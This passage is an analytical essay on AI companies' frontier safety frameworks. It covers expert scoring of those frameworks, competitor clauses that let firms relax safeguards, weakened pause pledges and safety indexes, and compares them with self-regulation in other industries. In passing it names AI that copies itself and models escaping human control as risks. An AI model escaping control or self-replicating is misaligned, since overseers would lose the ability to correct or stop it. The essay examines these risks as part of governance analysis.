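METR's count gives a vague sentence the same weight as a detailed rule. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference, using criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk.

They scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company got 0% if its framework didn't mention a criterion, 25% for partial coverage with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and up to 100% for an exemplary one. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher first assessed each criterion, and two others checked all 780 scores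 for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34% overall and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The low scores partly reflect the demanding benchmark, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. The comparison with METR's count is more informative:

| Element | Frameworks that have it (METR) | How well companies specified it (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 12 | Median of 20% for governance as a whole |
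| Safeguards for released models | 12 | Nobody above 40% |
| Security of model weights | 11 | From 0% to 74% |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Best score 50%; eight companies at 10% or less for numerical thresholds |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Seven companies at 10% or less |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Best score 50% |
| Elicitation | 7 | From 0% to 90% |

METR counts xAI among the companies that address the security of model weights. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% on this measure because the company wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". METR also counts Google DeepMind as having accountability, but the company scored 12% for governance. Google DeepMind had replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), so an outsider could no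 longer tell who was responsible.

### The officer who didn't spread

The companies differed most on governance, where Anthropic scored 49%, G42 38%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had for each criterion. It would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20% for the actual companies, but only 39% on risk analysis, compared with a median of 17%.

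The researchers suggest that these gaps have different causes. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI, so companies have little to copy. But banks have long had risk committees, internal auditors and independent reviewers, and several AI companies already describe something similar. G42 has a management risk committee and promises annual external audits, OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group, and Naver leaves final decisions to its board or a risk committee. Most of their competitors could have adopted these arrangements but did not.

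The most striking case is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has a central role in Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's protections against jailbreaks. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described such a post in any detail, and the median score for having one was 0%. Other companies had adopted the idea of a framework without the officer who, judging by the evidence from Anthropic, made it work.

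Meta's 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* makes a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for risk assessments, public reports and updates to the framework. The chief AI officer must make sure the director has enough staff, money and computing power. Meta could have taken this arrangement from Anthropic, whose officer also oversees resources, or from a large bank.

The scores are limited evidence of what companies do. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a careful company that writes little will score badly. They also scored whether a process existed, not how good it was, so a company could earn points for a threshold set far too high. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered leaders in AI. Those companies may have had better ideas, or they may have promised more because, with the models they had, they were unlikely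 to have to act on the promise. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall.

### Early and late adopters

The three companies that published first (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) averaged 29% in this study, and the other nine averaged 16%. This gap is little evidence that the standard lost content as it spread, because Magic and Naver, the next two to publish, scored lower than six of the seven companies that came after them. The first three had also had time to revise their frameworks and had larger safety teams than most of the others, which may explain some of the gap.

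*Customization or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) used surveys and public records from more than 2,700 American hospitals to study the spread of total quality management, a set of methods for measuring and improving everyday work. Early adopters tended to tailor it to their own problems and became more efficient. Late adopters tended to take the standard version that everyone by then expected, and gained more in legitimacy, meaning approval from outsiders, than in efficiency.

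So the late hospitals copied the programme more faithfully but benefited less from it. A researcher who compared only documents would have rated them highly. The hospitals chose when to adopt, though, so the early ones may have benefited more because they had more to fix.

A hospital that adapts a quality programme usually wants it to work better, because the hospital benefits from the savings. But an AI company that adapts a safety framework may want to fit it to its own products, or to remove the rule that could delay them. Cohere, for example, left out the danger of AI that copies itself, saying that research on it was immature. Leaving it out may be sensible for a company that sells fairly modest models to businesses, but it would also suit a company that wanted to avoid the expense of testing.

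A copy can keep a commitment that the original has dropped. Naver promised to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increased sixfold. Anthropic's first policy also had a three-month interval and a sixfold figure, although its sixfold figure was a safety margin. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024, a few months after Naver published its framework. If Naver took its numbers from Anthropic, its promise to test every three months outlasted the one it was based on.

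### Who relaxed first

The competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals proceed without comparable ones, gives the clearest view of how weaker terms spread. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief, traced it through successive versions of the frameworks. With the 2026 versions added, the order is as follows:

| Date | Company | What the company wrote |
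|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival reached or neared a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| February 2025 | Meta | A model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
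| April 2025 | OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival lacked comparable ones |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | It might adjust security if similar public models had less |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It would delay only in situations that depend on its competitors |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Weak safeguards on rivals' models count when it judges whether a risk is acceptable |
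| By June 2026 | Meta | The words "we will stop development" are gone |

Anthropic was first with both the narrow exception and the broad one. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all had some version of the idea within six months of the broad exception. In frameworks published in February 2025, Microsoft and Amazon also compare a model's dangers with those of tools already available, but they say less about what would follow from the comparison.

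The sequence doesn't prove that the others copied Anthropic, since they faced the same competitors at the same time. Meta built the comparison into its definition of danger and had no earlier framework to weaken. OpenAI's clause is the closest to Anthropic's because it begins from the same scenario. Its conditions are stricter, though, so if OpenAI copied the exception, it also improved it. Anthropic could act if a rival was only about to reach a threshold, and it did not promise to remain safer than the rival.

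Researchers disagree about when Google DeepMind adopted such a provision. Stelling and colleagues found none in the February 2025 version of its framework and date the provision to September. Williams and colleagues quote a sentence from the February version that makes Google DeepMind's adoption of its protocols depend on what others do. Both seem to have read the text correctly. The February sentence was a general warning, and by September the company had explained how a comparison with other models could affect a particular decision.

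### How one company's exception becomes another's baseline

Anthropic and OpenAI justified their clauses by arguing that if a dangerous model is already available, extra safeguards on a second one make little difference. Williams and colleagues point out that to apply this argument, a company would need to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not add to the danger. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it would know far less about a rival's model.

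The argument may also fail even when its facts are right. A terrorist might not have heard of the rival's model, might find it hard to run, or might do more with both models than with either alone. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because if each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing the second roughly doubles the chance of an escape.

Several companies with such clauses can also lower standards without any of them intending to. If five companies each relax a safeguard because doing so raises the total risk by only 2%, together they raise it by about 10%, and each can truthfully say that its own contribution was small. Williams and colleagues also describe a faster version, in which one reckless company's conduct allows all the others to relax their safeguards at once. They note that no aviation regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures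 because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Nobody has shown that this has happened, and OpenAI did not use its clause when Astra approached the Critical level.

Google DeepMind has gone furthest in making comparison with other developers routine. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, allows it to treat its security for a model as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. If every developer used that rule, they could all meet it with equally poor security. The company argues that some protections benefit society only if all the relevant developers adopt them.

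Google DeepMind also made improvements in the same document, adding a lower tier of thresholds to catch dangers earlier and raising its security standard to cover insiders and well-funded criminals. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds the new version better overall, but calls the governance section thin and notes how much depends on the company's own judgment.

### Changes without reasons

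Companies have also weakened their frameworks without mentioning competitors. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds and committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. In the final version that August, xAI removed the thresholds and the testing commitment, and changed "would" to "may" in many places.

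Google DeepMind made its thresholds less exact in September 2025. The earlier version described a model that speeds up AI research, for example to twice its 2020 to 2024 rate. The later version refers only to "historical rates", so outsiders have no number to check.

Neither company explained these changes clearly, though a company may have good reasons to drop a number that turned out to be wrong. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, which gave up more but came with a long public explanation. Publishing a change log with reasons would be among the easiest practices in Anthropic's policy to copy. OpenAI also publishes one.

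### Have all four leaders retreated?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Its reviewers wrote of "moving goalposts" and thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

The institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts worked from published documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies completed. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

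Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The other five companies got a D or worse. The four companies that had retreated from their pledges therefore still had the highest grades of the nine, partly because companies that never made a pledge could not retreat from one.

Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share that outlook. Two of them, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have publicly warned of disaster. The panel will probably treat any new condition on a pause as a loss. A reader who accepts Anthropic's argument that pausing unilaterally could make the world less safe would grade the same change differently.

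The texts allow a partial check. Anthropic gave up a firm promise, and OpenAI added an exception to its own. Meta's case is less clear. Meta had promised in its *Frontier AI Framework* that if a model reached the critical threshold and it could not reduce the danger, "we will stop development". Meta dropped those words from the 2026 version, but it still says there that it will continue developing a critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which is much the same promise.

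Meta also made its threshold easier to reach. Under the old definition, a model was critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without it, so an equally dangerous rival model would have kept Meta's model below the threshold. Now a model also qualifies if continuing to develop it "could substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Meta still uses the old test to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Meta calls the new framework "more rigorous", and it has a good case on this point. The Index moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth.

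Mistral, which came last, objected to the whole approach. It told Axios that the Index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because their customers build in whatever safety controls they need. It added that it is also dangerous for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint is reasonable for indicators that assume the developer controls how people use a model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework after promising at Seoul to publish one. Meta has also released models for anyone to download, and its framework sets out when a model would be too dangerous to release that way.

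The Index covers evidence only up to 3 June, so it misses OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's delays in November. Both companies showed more restraint in those cases than their revised texts required.

### A voluntary standard without penalties

The American chemical industry tried something similar in the 1980s and 1990s. Its trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in response to a 1984 gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, but the programme had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

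King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether membership in the programme reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join, and members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

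King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Without them, a poor performer can join, benefit from the reputation of better members and change very little. Because companies chose whether to join, members may have improved more slowly than non-members for reasons unrelated to the programme. Emissions records are also a poor measure of accidents, which had first frightened the public.

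Like Responsible Care, the Seoul pledge has no penalties, and companies that ignored it stayed on the list of signatories. But the AI companies with frameworks mostly do more about safety than their rivals, at least by the Index's grades, whereas the chemical companies that joined Responsible Care were the dirtier ones. The larger difference is that King and Lenox had a pollution figure for every plant. Nobody publishes a yearly figure for how much danger each AI company creates, so a similar failure in AI could go unnoticed for much longer.

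### Can a weak text become a floor?

Defenders of the frameworks can accept most of this and still argue that a weak shared text was worth having. Once twelve companies have published documents with the same headings, a legislature can make those headings compulsory and then demand more under each one. On this view, the frameworks should be compared with 2022, when no company had published anything like them.

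There is some evidence that regulation can supply content missing from companies' voluntary frameworks. METR found that three of the twelve frameworks had no capability thresholds, but California now requires large developers to describe theirs. The European Union's Code of Practice goes further and requires "measurable" tiers of risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Mistral among the Code's signatories. If one of its models poses systemic risk under EU law, Mistral will have to send officials the kind of safety framework it failed to publish after the Seoul summit.

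The law has also led OpenAI to address risks that it had stopped tracking under its Preparedness Framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties, covers harmful manipulation as well as nuclear and radiological weapons. The Index similarly reports that five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but it describes these as still lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear lines of authority.

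But legislators who start from what companies already do may also write the companies' exceptions into law. Williams and colleagues found that the European Code seems to let a company compare its security with that of models anyone can download. They could not tell whether it also lets a company relax its safeguards against misuse because a rival's are weaker. If the Commission allows that, the least careful developer on the market will help set the legal minimum for the rest.
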